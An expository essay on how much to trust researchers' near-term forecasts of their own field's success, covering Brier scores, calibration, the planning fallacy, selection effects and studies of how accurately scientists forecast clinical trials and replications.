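# How much weight to give researchers' near-term forecasts that their own field will succeed

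## What kind of claim a researcher's forecast is

Researchers often predict in public that their own field will reach some result by a certain date, such as a cure for a disease or a fusion power plant. Governments plan around these predictions and investors put money behind them. But the person who knows most about whether a field will succeed usually works in it, and so also has the most to gain if others believe it will, whether in grants, recruits, a higher share price, or just the sense of a career well spent. Here, an insider is someone in that position, and a near-term forecast is a claim that a result will arrive within about ten years. It would be naive to take an insider's near-term forecast at face value, but it still deserves some weight because hardly anyone else has better information. Before deciding how far to discount it, a listener needs to know what kind of claim it is,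 because many statements that sound like forecasts are something else.

### Five readings of one sentence

Suppose the head of a kidney laboratory tells a newspaper in 2026, "By 2034 our field will have a lab-grown kidney." If 2034 arrives without one, whether she was wrong depends on what she meant.

She may have been stating a goal. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, in OTexts' *Forecasting, planning and goals*, define goals as what one would like to happen, and complain that people too often set them without forecasting whether they are realistic. If so, her laboratory missed its target, but she said nothing false unless nobody there was really trying. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, was unusually open about stating a goal in October 2025. He said OpenAI was aiming for a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle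 East reported in *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern*. In 2026 OpenAI gave the same date, this time as an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then be doing a significant fraction of its research. The goal had become a hedged forecast, and the event had changed to a less demanding one than building a true automated researcher.

She may instead have had a probability in mind, say 70%. The missing kidney doesn't refute that forecast, because she allowed a 30% chance of it. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. Testing her 70% forecasts would require collecting many of them and checking whether about seven in ten came true, which is impossible if she has made only one.

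Laboratory heads often make their forecasts conditional, whether or not they say so. For example, they may predict that the kidney will arrive by 2034 if funding doubles. If the money never comes, nobody learns whether the forecast was right. If half of it comes, people will probably disagree about whether the forecast was tested. A funder also needs to know the chance of success without the grant. If the chance of a kidney is 60% with the grant and 55% without it, the grant raises the chance by only five percentage points.

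She could also have been warning that lab-grown kidneys are coming and that nobody has decided how to test them or who will get the first ones. A 10% chance of their arrival might be enough to justify that warning, so their absence in 2034 is weak evidence against her. She was wrong if the chance was too small to be worth preparing for. When a warning is about harm, people who heed it may prevent the harm, which makes the warning look like a false alarm.

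Finally, she may have been willing to bet on her forecast, in which case she loses the stake if she is wrong. Mother Jones' *The New York Times Should Run a Betting Market* quotes the economist Alex Tabarrok's argument that "willingness to bet signals honest belief", because a bet costs an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. How much a bet reveals depends on its terms. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years researchers would find a "clear" neural pattern underlying consciousness, according to Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled*. Chalmers won, and Koch settled the bet in 2023, as Nautilus reported. An even-stakes bet like this suggests that Koch put the chance above 50%, but it would fit 55% as well as 95%, and a case of wine due in 25 years is a small penalty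 for being wrong.

In practice, people mix these kinds of claim. One example comes from interpretability, the research that tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal computations. Developers hope to use it to check whether powerful models have dangerous tendencies, including ones the models might hide, and the check is most useful if it is ready before those models are. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, sets a goal for 2027, bets strongly on success within five to ten years, says success is likelier if more researchers join in, and warns that AI may advance too fast for even that timetable. Quoting only one of these statements can make him sound much more or much less confident than he does in the whole essay.

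### What a forecast needs before anyone can score it

To check a forecast later, you need an event, a date, a probability and a judge. Most forecasts lack at least one. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes how the grant-making foundation tried to learn from old predictions and mostly failed because so few could be checked. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 was precise enough, but a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" by some date between 1971 and 1991 was too vague. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

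The most common problem with forecasts of scientific success is that the event is vague, because "success" can mean at least three things. It might mean a laboratory result, such as one kidney filtering blood in a pig for a month. It might mean a working tool, such as an approved kidney that surgeons can order and transplant. Or it might mean that thousands of patients a year receive one. These can be years apart, and a newspaper's readers may think of the patients when the speaker meant the pig. Amodei concedes something similar about interpretability, where there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value". The event in the consciousness bet was vague too. In one account the pattern had to be "clear", and in another, by New Scientist (2018), Koch needed "a specific signature of consciousness in the brain". Two people could have looked at the same brain scans and disagreed about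 who had won, depending on how strictly they read the terms.

Readers can misread a forecast that comes without a numerical probability. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as encouragement.

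A forecast also needs a judge, someone to decide what happened using information that still exists when the date comes. Even a forecast that looks precise can be hard to judge. Open Philanthropy cites a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000. The two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Often nobody checks the forecasts. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, the people behind even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies never went back to check them.

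Professional forecasters also sometimes leave out probabilities or define events too loosely. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that a government intelligence unit had made over about six years. The analysts' job was to be specific, and they normally attached numbers to their judgments, but about 16% of their forecasts had only words such as "could" or "might". About 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event clearly enough.

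### The inside view and the outside view

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency, described two approaches to estimating a probability, which later writers call the inside view and the outside view. The inside view uses the details of the case. For the kidney, that means listing the remaining problems, such as growing the blood vessels and preventing rejection, and estimating how long each will take. The outside view sets those details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. The set of similar cases is the reference class, and the share of them in which the event happened is the base rate. If twenty heads of organ-growing laboratories had promised an organ within eight years, and three had delivered, the base rate would be 15%.

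Kahneman and Tversky thought that people rely far too much on the inside view, and so allow too little time for their projects. Part of their explanation is that many things can delay a project, even if each is unlikely. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no workers strike and the weather is good. If a project has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. Someone who looks at the steps one at a time sees that each is very likely to go to plan, and so has no obvious reason to worry.

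A weakness of the outside view is that somebody must choose the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of forecasting a new book's sales. One could compare it with other books by the same author, which are similar but few, or with all hardback novels, which are plentiful but too mixed to tell one much. They thought some questions, such as the date of a cure for leukaemia, had hardly any record to consult. Forecasts of scientific breakthroughs seem to share this problem, since nearly all of them concern something that has never happened before. But Kahneman and Tversky also suggest a solution, which is to choose a quantity that can be compared across cases. New technologies have little in common in what they cost, but one can compare the percentage by which each went over budget. Similarly, there is no record of lab-grown kidneys arriving, but one can count how often laboratory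 heads have met the dates they named.

The inside view still has some value, because the head of a laboratory may know about an experiment that worked last week, which no base rate includes.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Once a group of forecasts has come due, we can assess their calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a researcher is well calibrated, about 70% of the events she called 70% likely will have happened. Discrimination is how well the forecasts distinguish the cases that succeed from those that fail. A researcher whose forecasts discriminate well tends to give higher probabilities to the projects that end up working.

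The usual overall measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. It comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a three-page paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. In the version now common (Brier's own gives numbers twice as large for yes-or-no events),

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

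where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $f_i$ is the probability stated for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose the kidney researcher made three forecasts:

| Event | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney works in a pig by 2028 | 0.9 | happened (1) | 0.01 |
| First human transplant by 2030 | 0.7 | did not happen (0) | 0.49 |
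| Regulator's approval by 2031 | 0.2 | did not happen (0) | 0.04 |

The gaps add up to 0.54, so her score is 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 she would have got by saying 50% every time. Nearly all of her penalty comes from the one forecast she made confidently and got wrong.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If a forecaster believes something has a 70% chance of happening, she should expect an average penalty of 0.21 for stating 70% and 0.30 for rounding up to 100% for effect. Brier remarked that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

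A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one where the event happens 90% of the time and one where it happens 10% of the time. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, since half of the events do happen, but the forecasts don't help tell the two kinds apart. That forecaster's Brier score is 0.25, worse than the 0.09 that someone who knew which kind was which would get.

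The opposite case, bad calibration with good discrimination, is more relevant to judging optimists' forecasts. Suppose an insider gives ten projects a 90% chance of success and another ten a 50% chance. Four of the first group succeed and one of the second. Her Brier score is 0.37, much worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. But the projects she favoured succeeded four times as often as the rest. If we replace every 90% with 40% and every 50% with 10%, the score drops to 0.165, which is better than the 0.19 from giving every project the overall success rate of 25%. The correction added no information about individual projects beyond what was already in her ranking.

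A common measure of discrimination, the AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Any correction that lowers all the forecasts but never reverses the order of two can therefore change the AUC only by creating ties. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a paper on machine-learning classifiers, proves this and concludes that calibration is fixable while discrimination is the hard part.

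Real forecasters' probabilities can be badly off and still carry information. Brier tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecaster put the chance at 80% or more, it rained half the time; when the forecaster put it below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The numbers were much too high at the top of the scale, and Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the scale. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) found in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* that researchers who run clinical trials also overrate their own chances, though they can partly tell which trials will succeed. Forecasters can also be too timid, as the intelligence analysts studied by Mandel and Barnes were. Pushing the analysts' numbers towards the extremes, so that 75% became 90%, cut the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7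 percentage points to under 5.

That last figure probably makes the correction look slightly better than it is, because Mandel and Barnes chose the size of the correction using the same forecasts on which they then tested it. A bigger problem for insiders' forecasts is that this kind of correction requires a record of how often the forecaster's 90% claims, or at least those of similar people, came true. A scientist who names a date once in a career leaves no such record. No correction can help with an insider who says 90% about everything, either, because those forecasts don't separate more likely outcomes from less likely ones.

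## How insiders' forecasts score when outcomes are recorded

A researcher can score scientists' forecasts as a group even when each scientist makes only one. A few teams have done this by collecting several hundred forecasts and waiting a few years for the outcomes. Their results show how scientists' probabilities compare with what happened, but nearly all the forecasts concern something narrow, such as the result of one drug trial, which is very different from forecasting that a field will reach a breakthrough.

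### Investigators forecasting their own trials

The clinical researchers whom Benjamin and colleagues surveyed best fit the definition of an insider, since each was forecasting a trial they were running. Every month from September 2013 to April 2017, the team searched a public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, for new trials that had not yet recruited anyone. They emailed the principal investigator, the scientist in charge, and asked how likely the trial was to get a positive result, meaning a statistically significant benefit (one too large to put down easily to chance) on its main measure. They also asked how likely it was to recruit as many patients as planned, and to finish by the date in its registration. The survey took under five minutes, and respondents were not paid.

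Of the 4,443 investigators who received the email, 740 (16.7%) answered. Most of their trials had not reported results when the team stopped collecting outcomes in June 2019, so the figures for scientific results cover only 104 trials. The team could check recruitment for 281 trials and timing for 536.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Brier score from the base rate | AUC |
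|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The base-rate column shows the score from ignoring the investigators and predicting the historical success rate for every trial. Benjamin and colleagues used drug-development statistics to set that rate at 48.3% for positive results, and thousands of other registered trials to set it at 54.0% for recruitment and 27.3% for finishing on time. On scientific results, the investigators scored no better than the base rate or someone who always said 50%. On recruitment they scored much worse than either, and on timing their score was more than twice as bad as always saying 50%.

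The base rate for timing was itself too optimistic, at 27.3% when only 13.4% of the investigators' trials finished on time. This is probably partly because it came only from trials that had finished by December 2019, which excludes overdue trials that were still running. Even so, it was much more accurate than the investigators' forecasts, so an outside view can be off by a factor of two and still greatly improve on asking the person in charge.

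Investigators' forecasts were wrong by such different amounts that a funder could not apply one standard discount to them. The average forecast was 16 percentage points too high for results, 36 for recruitment and 59 for timing. Investigators were more hopeful about finishing on time than about getting a positive result, though finishing on time was much rarer, so their forecasts seem to have had little to do with how hard each was to achieve.

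The investigators could predict positive results to some extent, though. Their AUC, which measures how well forecasts separate trials with positive results from those without, was 0.76, where random guessing gives 0.5. When an investigator thought a positive result was more likely than not, the trial produced one 56% of the time, compared with 43% for all trials. When an investigator thought a trial would probably finish on time, it did so 14% of the time, compared with 13% for all trials, so these forecasts were almost uninformative.

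The forecasts of results are therefore worth correcting. They were 16 points too high on average, which adds about 0.03 (0.163 squared) to their Brier score. Subtracting 16 points from every forecast lowers the score from 0.25 to about 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 from giving every trial the true success rate of 43.3%. With 104 trials, an advantage that small could be luck, and choosing the discount after seeing the results overstates it.

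About 15% of the investigators put the chance of a positive result at 10% or less, while 22% put it at 90% or more. Forecasts of 90% or more are hard to defend even for someone who is sure that the treatment works, because researchers commonly plan a trial with enough patients to give it an 80% chance of detecting the benefit they expect. Even if their expectations are realistic, about one trial in five will miss a real benefit.

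The low response rate is a worry, though the investigators who answered had citation records much like those of a sample who didn't. The missing outcomes may matter more, because Benjamin and colleagues suspect that the trials that had reported by 2019 were somewhat more likely to have had good results. If so, the full record would look worse than this one. Some investigators may also have given numbers they didn't believe because they wanted to sound confident.

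No outsiders forecast the same trials, so the survey cannot show that running a trial makes someone more optimistic about it. Benjamin and colleagues mention an earlier study of neurology trials in which investigators were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. Perhaps the whole specialty is optimistic, not only the people running the trials.

### Specialists and their neighbours

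If so, comparing specialists in a topic with scientists who work near it is more telling. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) made this comparison in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology was repeating experiments from prominent papers to see whether the results held up. In the survey, 138 cancer researchers gave forecasts for six of these experiments, all on mice with tumours.

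On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and a 50% chance that the effect would be at least as large. Five of the six repeats had reported by the time the paper came out, and none of the five succeeded by either measure. The researchers' Brier score for statistical significance was 0.55, slightly worse than the trial investigators' score on timing. Scientists at the drug company Amgen had already reported failing to reproduce 89% of the cancer studies they tried. Someone who used that base rate to give every experiment an 11% chance would have scored about 0.01.

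The team had found its participants through papers related to particular experiments, so it could compare people's forecasts on their own topic with their forecasts on others. They did worse on their own topics, with a Brier score of 0.61 against 0.52. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to 0.15, so there may be no real difference. Researchers with strong citation records did better than the rest. When forecasting effect sizes, the most cited third scored 0.17, which is better than the score from always answering 50%.

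These comparisons reveal less about skill than they seem to, because every repeat failed. When nothing succeeds, the most pessimistic person gets the best score, whatever the reason for the pessimism. Benjamin and colleagues can show only that specialists were more hopeful about work on their own topic (63% of those forecasts were 75% or higher, against 51% for other topics) and that highly cited researchers were less hopeful. If all five repeats had succeeded, the specialists would have scored better with the same answers. Only about 6% of the invited researchers took part. Critics also blamed some of the failures on the way the project repeated the experiments. If the critics are right, the forecasters overestimated how easily another laboratory could repeat the work, rather than trusting bad results.

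Researchers can partly predict which findings will replicate. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, reviewed 104 papers that collected forecasts of social science findings. The average survey forecast had a correlation of 0.47 with whether a finding replicated, and betting market prices had a slightly higher correlation of 0.54.

Studies with mixed outcomes also give a fairer test of whether specialists forecast better. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) had nearly 10,000 online workers press two keys in turn for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. They varied one paragraph of the instructions to test what made people work harder, for example a cash bonus, a donation to charity or a comparison with other workers. They then showed 208 academics the average scores from three versions and asked them to forecast the averages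 for the other 15.

Academics who had written a paper about the motive in question did not forecast more accurately than those who had not. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and PhD students did at least as well as either. The least cited third of the academics had the best scores, the reverse of the pattern among the cancer researchers. The academics had expected their most cited colleagues to do better.

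DellaVigna and Pope also asked undergraduates, MBA students and online workers for forecasts. These groups were worse than the academics at guessing the scores, but about as good at ranking the 15 versions from least to most effective. The online workers' average forecasts were too low overall, yet their ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, compared with 0.83 for the academics. The academics' advantage was in estimating the general level of the scores, and errors in level are easier to correct than errors in ranking.

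In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found much the same on a far larger scale. They analysed the first 100 projects on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect forecasts of what their studies will find. More than 4,700 people had made 53,298 forecasts, and 66 of the projects had results to check them against. Academics were more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the study's field did not improve accuracy.

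More confident forecasters were less accurate. Vivalt explains that this comes from differences between people. The best forecasters are usually less sure of themselves than others, but a given person tends to be slightly more accurate when more confident. So an insider's confidence might be informative if you know how confident she normally is, but a newspaper reader who is reading about her for the first time doesn't know that.

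The most favourable evidence for specialists comes from two tournaments on social trends, though even there their advantage is small. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports both tournaments, in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts of up to 12 measures of American society, including life satisfaction, racial bias and support for each political party. The teams received more than three years of past data. In the first tournament, which began in May 2020, 86 teams forecast a year ahead. In the second, 120 teams forecast the last six months of the same 12-month period and also had data from the start of the pandemic.

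The organisers compared the teams with three simple rules: repeat the historical average, let the latest value drift at random, or extend a straight line. The social scientists beat all three rules on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. Overall, they were no more accurate than 802 members of the public, though they did better on four measures. Teams with a member who had published on the topic were more accurate, but this explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. More confident teams were no more accurate than less confident ones.

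These tournaments measured whether knowing a subject helps people predict it. The teams had no stake in whether life satisfaction rose or fell, so their errors don't show whether researchers are too optimistic about their own work. Inexperience may partly explain the teams' poor results. About 80% of the participants had never made formal forecasts, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change*, and roughly half of the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the data. The teams that used the data were more accurate.

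Expertise can still make forecasts more accurate. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public in April 2020. Both groups predicted the pandemic's effects by the end of the year. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated than even the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test. However, they substantially underestimated how bad the pandemic would get. General training in a relevant discipline seems to help in several of these studies, but specialising further in the exact topic of the forecast usually adds little and may come with extra optimism.

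Past accuracy is a better guide than credentials. In the key-pressing study, people whose forecasts were close for one version tended to be close for the others, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that the same people did well across different projects. In the tournaments, accuracy in the first round correlated with accuracy in the second on 11 of the 12 measures, although only one of the first round's top teams was among the winners again. This suggests asking an insider who predicts a breakthrough in eight years to also forecast what her laboratory will achieve in the next twelve months, since people could check that forecast long before the larger one comes due.

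### Effect sizes and averages

Success is usually a matter of degree, so it also matters whether researchers can predict how well something will work. Forecasters on the Social Science Prediction Platform tended to overestimate the effects of the programmes that researchers were testing, though their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Vivalt advises shrinking the effects they predict by about half. If forecasters expect a training scheme to raise employment by ten percentage points, five is a better guess.

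Researchers who correctly forecast that a treatment works can still badly overestimate a trial's chance of success if they overestimate the size of the effect. Suppose a team recruits enough people to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is as large as forecast. The forecast effect must then be about 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the team's estimate. The estimate counts as significant if it is above about 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect is half as large as forecast, or 1.4 standard errors, the estimate passes 1.96 only when chance adds at least 0.56, which happens about 29% of the time. The team would need four times as many participants to get back to 80%.

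The advice to halve is based on an average over social science projects, so the same fraction may not apply to fusion or organ growing. Halving also can't correct a forecast that gets the direction of an effect wrong. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers handed "lost" wallets to strangers to see how many people would return them. Economists predicted that 69% of people would return an empty wallet and 66% would return one with $94 in it. The actual rates were 39% for the empty wallet and 66% for the one with $94. The economists were right about the full wallet but missed the main finding, that people were more likely to return a wallet when it held more money.

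Another remedy is to average several people's forecasts. In the key-pressing study, a typical academic's forecast was off by 169 points. The average forecast of all 208 academics was off by 93 points and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Most of the gain came from the first few people. Averages of five academics were off by 114 points, and averages of twenty by 99.

The gain tails off because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If everyone shares an error $b$, and each person adds an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, then for $N$ people

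$$\text{expected squared error of the average} = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

Averaging more people's forecasts shrinks their individual errors towards zero but leaves their shared error unchanged. The shared error was small in the key-pressing study, so the average did well. It was large in the cancer survey, where dozens of researchers forecast each experiment and their average still gave about a 75% chance of success for a set of experiments that all failed. Averaging dates from twenty heads of kidney laboratories would cancel out their individual errors but not any optimism they share. If the shared error is the main problem, a few forecasts from outside the field, or a base rate, would probably help more than another twenty from inside it.

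### From one study to a whole field

These findings are at most indirect evidence of how far to believe a forecast that a field will have a lab-grown kidney by 2034. The trial investigators were forecasting well-defined events of a kind that has happened thousands of times. About 43% of their trials gave a positive result, so an average forecast of 60% could not be very far off. Nobody has a comparable figure for breakthroughs that researchers expect within ten years. If that figure were 10%, an average forecast of 60% would be 50 points too high instead of 16.

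Researchers can overrate their own projects without overrating their field, because a field can succeed when just one of its projects does. Suppose ten laboratories try independent approaches, each with a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Even if the head of each laboratory put its chance at 40%, four times too high, a forecast of 50% for the field would still be too low. But laboratories in one field often rely on the same assumption, and if it is false they all fail. This shared risk puts the field's chance well below 65%, and it means that adding laboratories helps less than it appears to.

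Insiders were too pessimistic about Covid-19 vaccines. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) compared the public's expectations with forecasts that 28 vaccine experts had made in June and July 2020. By then 22 vaccines were in human trials, three of them in the final phase. The experts' median estimate was that the general public in the United States or Canada would be able to get a vaccine in September or October 2021. The public was able to get one in late spring that year. The press had been reporting a date in early 2021, which was closer than the experts' estimate. The experts also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show a benefit, and the first large trials succeeded.

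This was a single event with extraordinary funding and urgency, and only 28 of the 72 experts approached took part, so it is weak evidence about how fields usually fare. But it is one of the few cases where somebody recorded insiders' forecasts for a whole field and then checked them, and the error went in the opposite direction from the one in the trial survey. The trial investigators' 59-point overestimate is therefore a poor basis for correcting every date that a scientist gives.

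The forecasters in all these studies also chose to take part, which is another reason for caution. DellaVigna and Pope got answers from 68% of the academics they approached, but they approached only people they had some connection with. Many of the forecasts on the Social Science Prediction Platform come from unusually keen people. A World Bank blog describes a panel of just over 60 academics and graduate students who agreed to forecast regularly, and DellaVigna and Vivalt found that panel members were more accurate than other forecasters. Ordinary specialists may therefore be less accurate than the platform's averages suggest.

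Forecasts that reach the public are selected differently from survey answers. Benjamin and colleagues wrote to thousands of investigators whether or not they had anything to announce, while a journalist is more likely to quote a laboratory head who gives a date such as 2034 than one who says she has no idea. This selection alone probably makes public forecasts more optimistic than the survey answers, even if every speaker is sincere, but none of these studies measures by how much.

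The difference between forecasting results and forecasting dates seems most likely to carry over. A near-term forecast claims both that something will work and when. The trial investigators had some insight into whether their treatments would work but almost none into whether their trials would finish on time. The vaccine experts also got the date wrong, though their forecast was several months too late rather than too early. If the head of the kidney laboratory says that one method of growing blood vessels is more promising than another, that opinion probably deserves more weight than her forecast of 2034.

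## Why insiders' forecasts lean optimistic, and when they do not

The head of the kidney laboratory could be honest and well informed and still name a date that is years too early, because her plan may leave out most of what could go wrong. She may also have chosen to work on kidneys because she was more hopeful about them than other biologists were, and she may be applying for a grant she would lose if she named a later date. How much to discount her forecast depends on the reason for her optimism, from not at all if it comes from real knowledge to perhaps a great deal if she chose the date to please a funder.

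### Planning

People usually estimate when a job will be finished by imagining themselves doing it, so their estimate is the date the job would end if everything went to plan. Psychologists call the resulting error the planning fallacy. People believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects ran late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) studied this error in students.

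Researchers asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their honours theses for a best guess of when they would submit. The 33 who submitted within the next two semesters had guessed 33.9 days on average, but took 55.5. Only 30% of the students submitted by the date they had guessed. The researchers had also asked when the thesis would be done if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half of the students met even that date.

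The students' guesses were still informative. Students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77, whereas the trial investigators' forecasts of timing were nearly worthless. Multiplying every student's guess by about 1.6 would have removed the average error without changing the order of the guesses.

The students' optimism was probably sincere, not just a stated hope or an attempt to look efficient. Buehler and colleagues tested this with 104 students, who each named an academic task and another task that they meant to finish within a week. Those who knew that the researchers would compare their predictions with what happened were just as optimistic as those who didn't. On the academic tasks, the students were 74% sure on average that they would finish by the date they gave, and 37% did. Warning insiders that someone will check their forecasts may therefore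 not make them less optimistic.

Next, the researchers recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish a task. About 71% of the thoughts were about plans for the task and how it would progress, 3% were about problems that might come up, and 1% were about past problems. The students could remember being late before, but they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that task, more so than when they explained why a friend had been late. The head of a laboratory can do the same. If she missed a deadline because a supplier went bankrupt, she can reasonably say that this won't happen again, but overlook that something else will probably delay the next project.

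Remembering past delays doesn't help much unless people connect them to their current task. In another experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to do a computer exercise that took about an hour. When the researchers gave no special instructions, 29% of students finished by the date they had predicted. Among students who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished, 38% did, a difference that could be due to chance. A third group recalled this and also described how this exercise could follow their usual pattern, and 60% of them finished by their predicted date.

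However, the typical prediction was off by about two days with or without the extra instructions. The imagination exercise had made some students too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out the errors of those who were still too optimistic. Such a correction would be useful to a funder with fifty projects, who mostly cares about the average, but much less useful to a patient waiting for one.

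Outsiders made the opposite mistake. The researchers asked other students to predict when the students without special instructions would finish the exercise. These observers thought far more about past performance and what might go wrong than the students doing the exercise did, and on average they expected it to take 8.5 days. The students had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers' typical error was no smaller than the students'. Replacing an insider's schedule with a sceptical outsider's may therefore change the direction of the error without reducing its size.

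*Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites studies that found it in many personal, academic and work tasks. Most of these are tasks that people know how to do, such as writing a thesis. When nobody has ever done the task, as with growing a kidney in a lab, a plan presumably leaves out more, because some of the problems are still unknown.

Even a complete plan can mislead, because the risks of its steps add up. Suppose a kidney needs six things to go right. The cells have to grow, form filtering units, connect to blood vessels, escape rejection, work for months in an animal and pass a human trial. If each step has an 85% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

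$$0.85^6 \approx 0.38$$

or 38%. Each step will probably work, and the kidney probably won't. Small errors also compound. If the researcher is ten points too hopeful about every step, so that the true figure is 75%, the chance of a kidney drops to 18%.

A sceptic can easily misuse this arithmetic to make success look too unlikely. Splitting the plan into twelve steps and giving each 85% again yields 14% for the same kidney, but steps half as big should each get about 92%. The steps may also not be independent. If they all rely on one technique, they might all succeed or fail together, and then the chance is 85%, not 38%. Laboratories can often try another way, too. If each of the six steps has two independent routes, each with an 85% chance, the chance of getting through all six rises to 87%. Whether 38% is too low or too high depends on how much the steps share and how many alternatives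 there are, and an insider is often the best person to ask about both.

Forecast dates can also be too early because work can run late by much more than it can finish early. Suppose a plan has four stages, one after another, and each usually takes two years. Adding them up gives eight years, so someone in 2026 might forecast success in 2034. Now suppose that one time in five, a stage runs into trouble and takes five years. Two years is still the most likely length of each stage, but the chance that no stage runs into trouble is only $0.8^4$, or 41%, and the average total is 10.4 years, which means 2036.

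### Who joins a field

Insiders could be too optimistic as a group even if none of them had planned badly, because people tend to join fields that they rate highly. Imagine that a large number of young biologists each estimate the chance that their profession will grow a working kidney within ten years. Their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 30% and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15 percentage points. Only those whose estimate is above 45% decide to spend their careers on it, which is about 16% of them. The average estimate among those who join is

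$$30 + 15 \times \frac{\phi(1)}{1 - \Phi(1)} = 30 + 15 \times \frac{0.242}{0.159} \approx 53$$

where $\phi(1)$ is the height of the standard bell curve one standard deviation above its average, and $1 - \Phi(1)$ is the share of the curve beyond that point.

If the true chance is 30%, the insiders' estimate is 23 points too high, even though nobody exaggerated. The biologists' method of estimating was as likely to err low as high, but those who erred low are working on something else. Averaging more insiders' estimates wouldn't help, because the same selection affects them all.

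Whether a listener should subtract those 23 points depends on why the estimates differed. If all the biologists had read the same papers, and the ones who joined were more cheerful by temperament or had happened to give more weight to one encouraging result, the differences are noise and 30% is the better figure. But the ones who joined may have worked in a laboratory where a piece of tissue had just started to filter blood. In that case their higher estimates reflect something the others didn't know, 53% may be about right, and the biologists who did not join are too pessimistic.

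Usually there will be some of each. Suppose each biologist is judging a different approach to growing a kidney, and that a share $k$ of the variance in their estimates comes from real differences between the approaches, with the rest coming from error. For an approach that its supporter rates at $x$%, the best estimate is then

$$30 + k(x - 30)$$

This gives 30% when $k$ is 0, whatever the supporter thinks, and the supporter's own figure when $k$ is 1. If half of the variance is real, insiders who average 53% should come down to about 41%. Nobody can look up $k$ for a real field, but one can ask an insider what she has seen that a well-read biologist in a neighbouring field has not. If she can name it, and seeing it makes the neighbour more hopeful, that suggests her optimism reflects knowledge.

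This model is only arithmetic, and testing it properly would require forecasts from people who considered a field and then stayed out of it. The survey of cancer researchers comes fairly close. Specialists were more hopeful about their own topics, as the model predicts, and less likely to be very doubtful. Benjamin and colleagues found that 8% of forecasts on a researcher's own topic were 25% or lower, compared with 15% on other topics. But the specialists may have become attached to their topics after choosing them, which would produce the same pattern.

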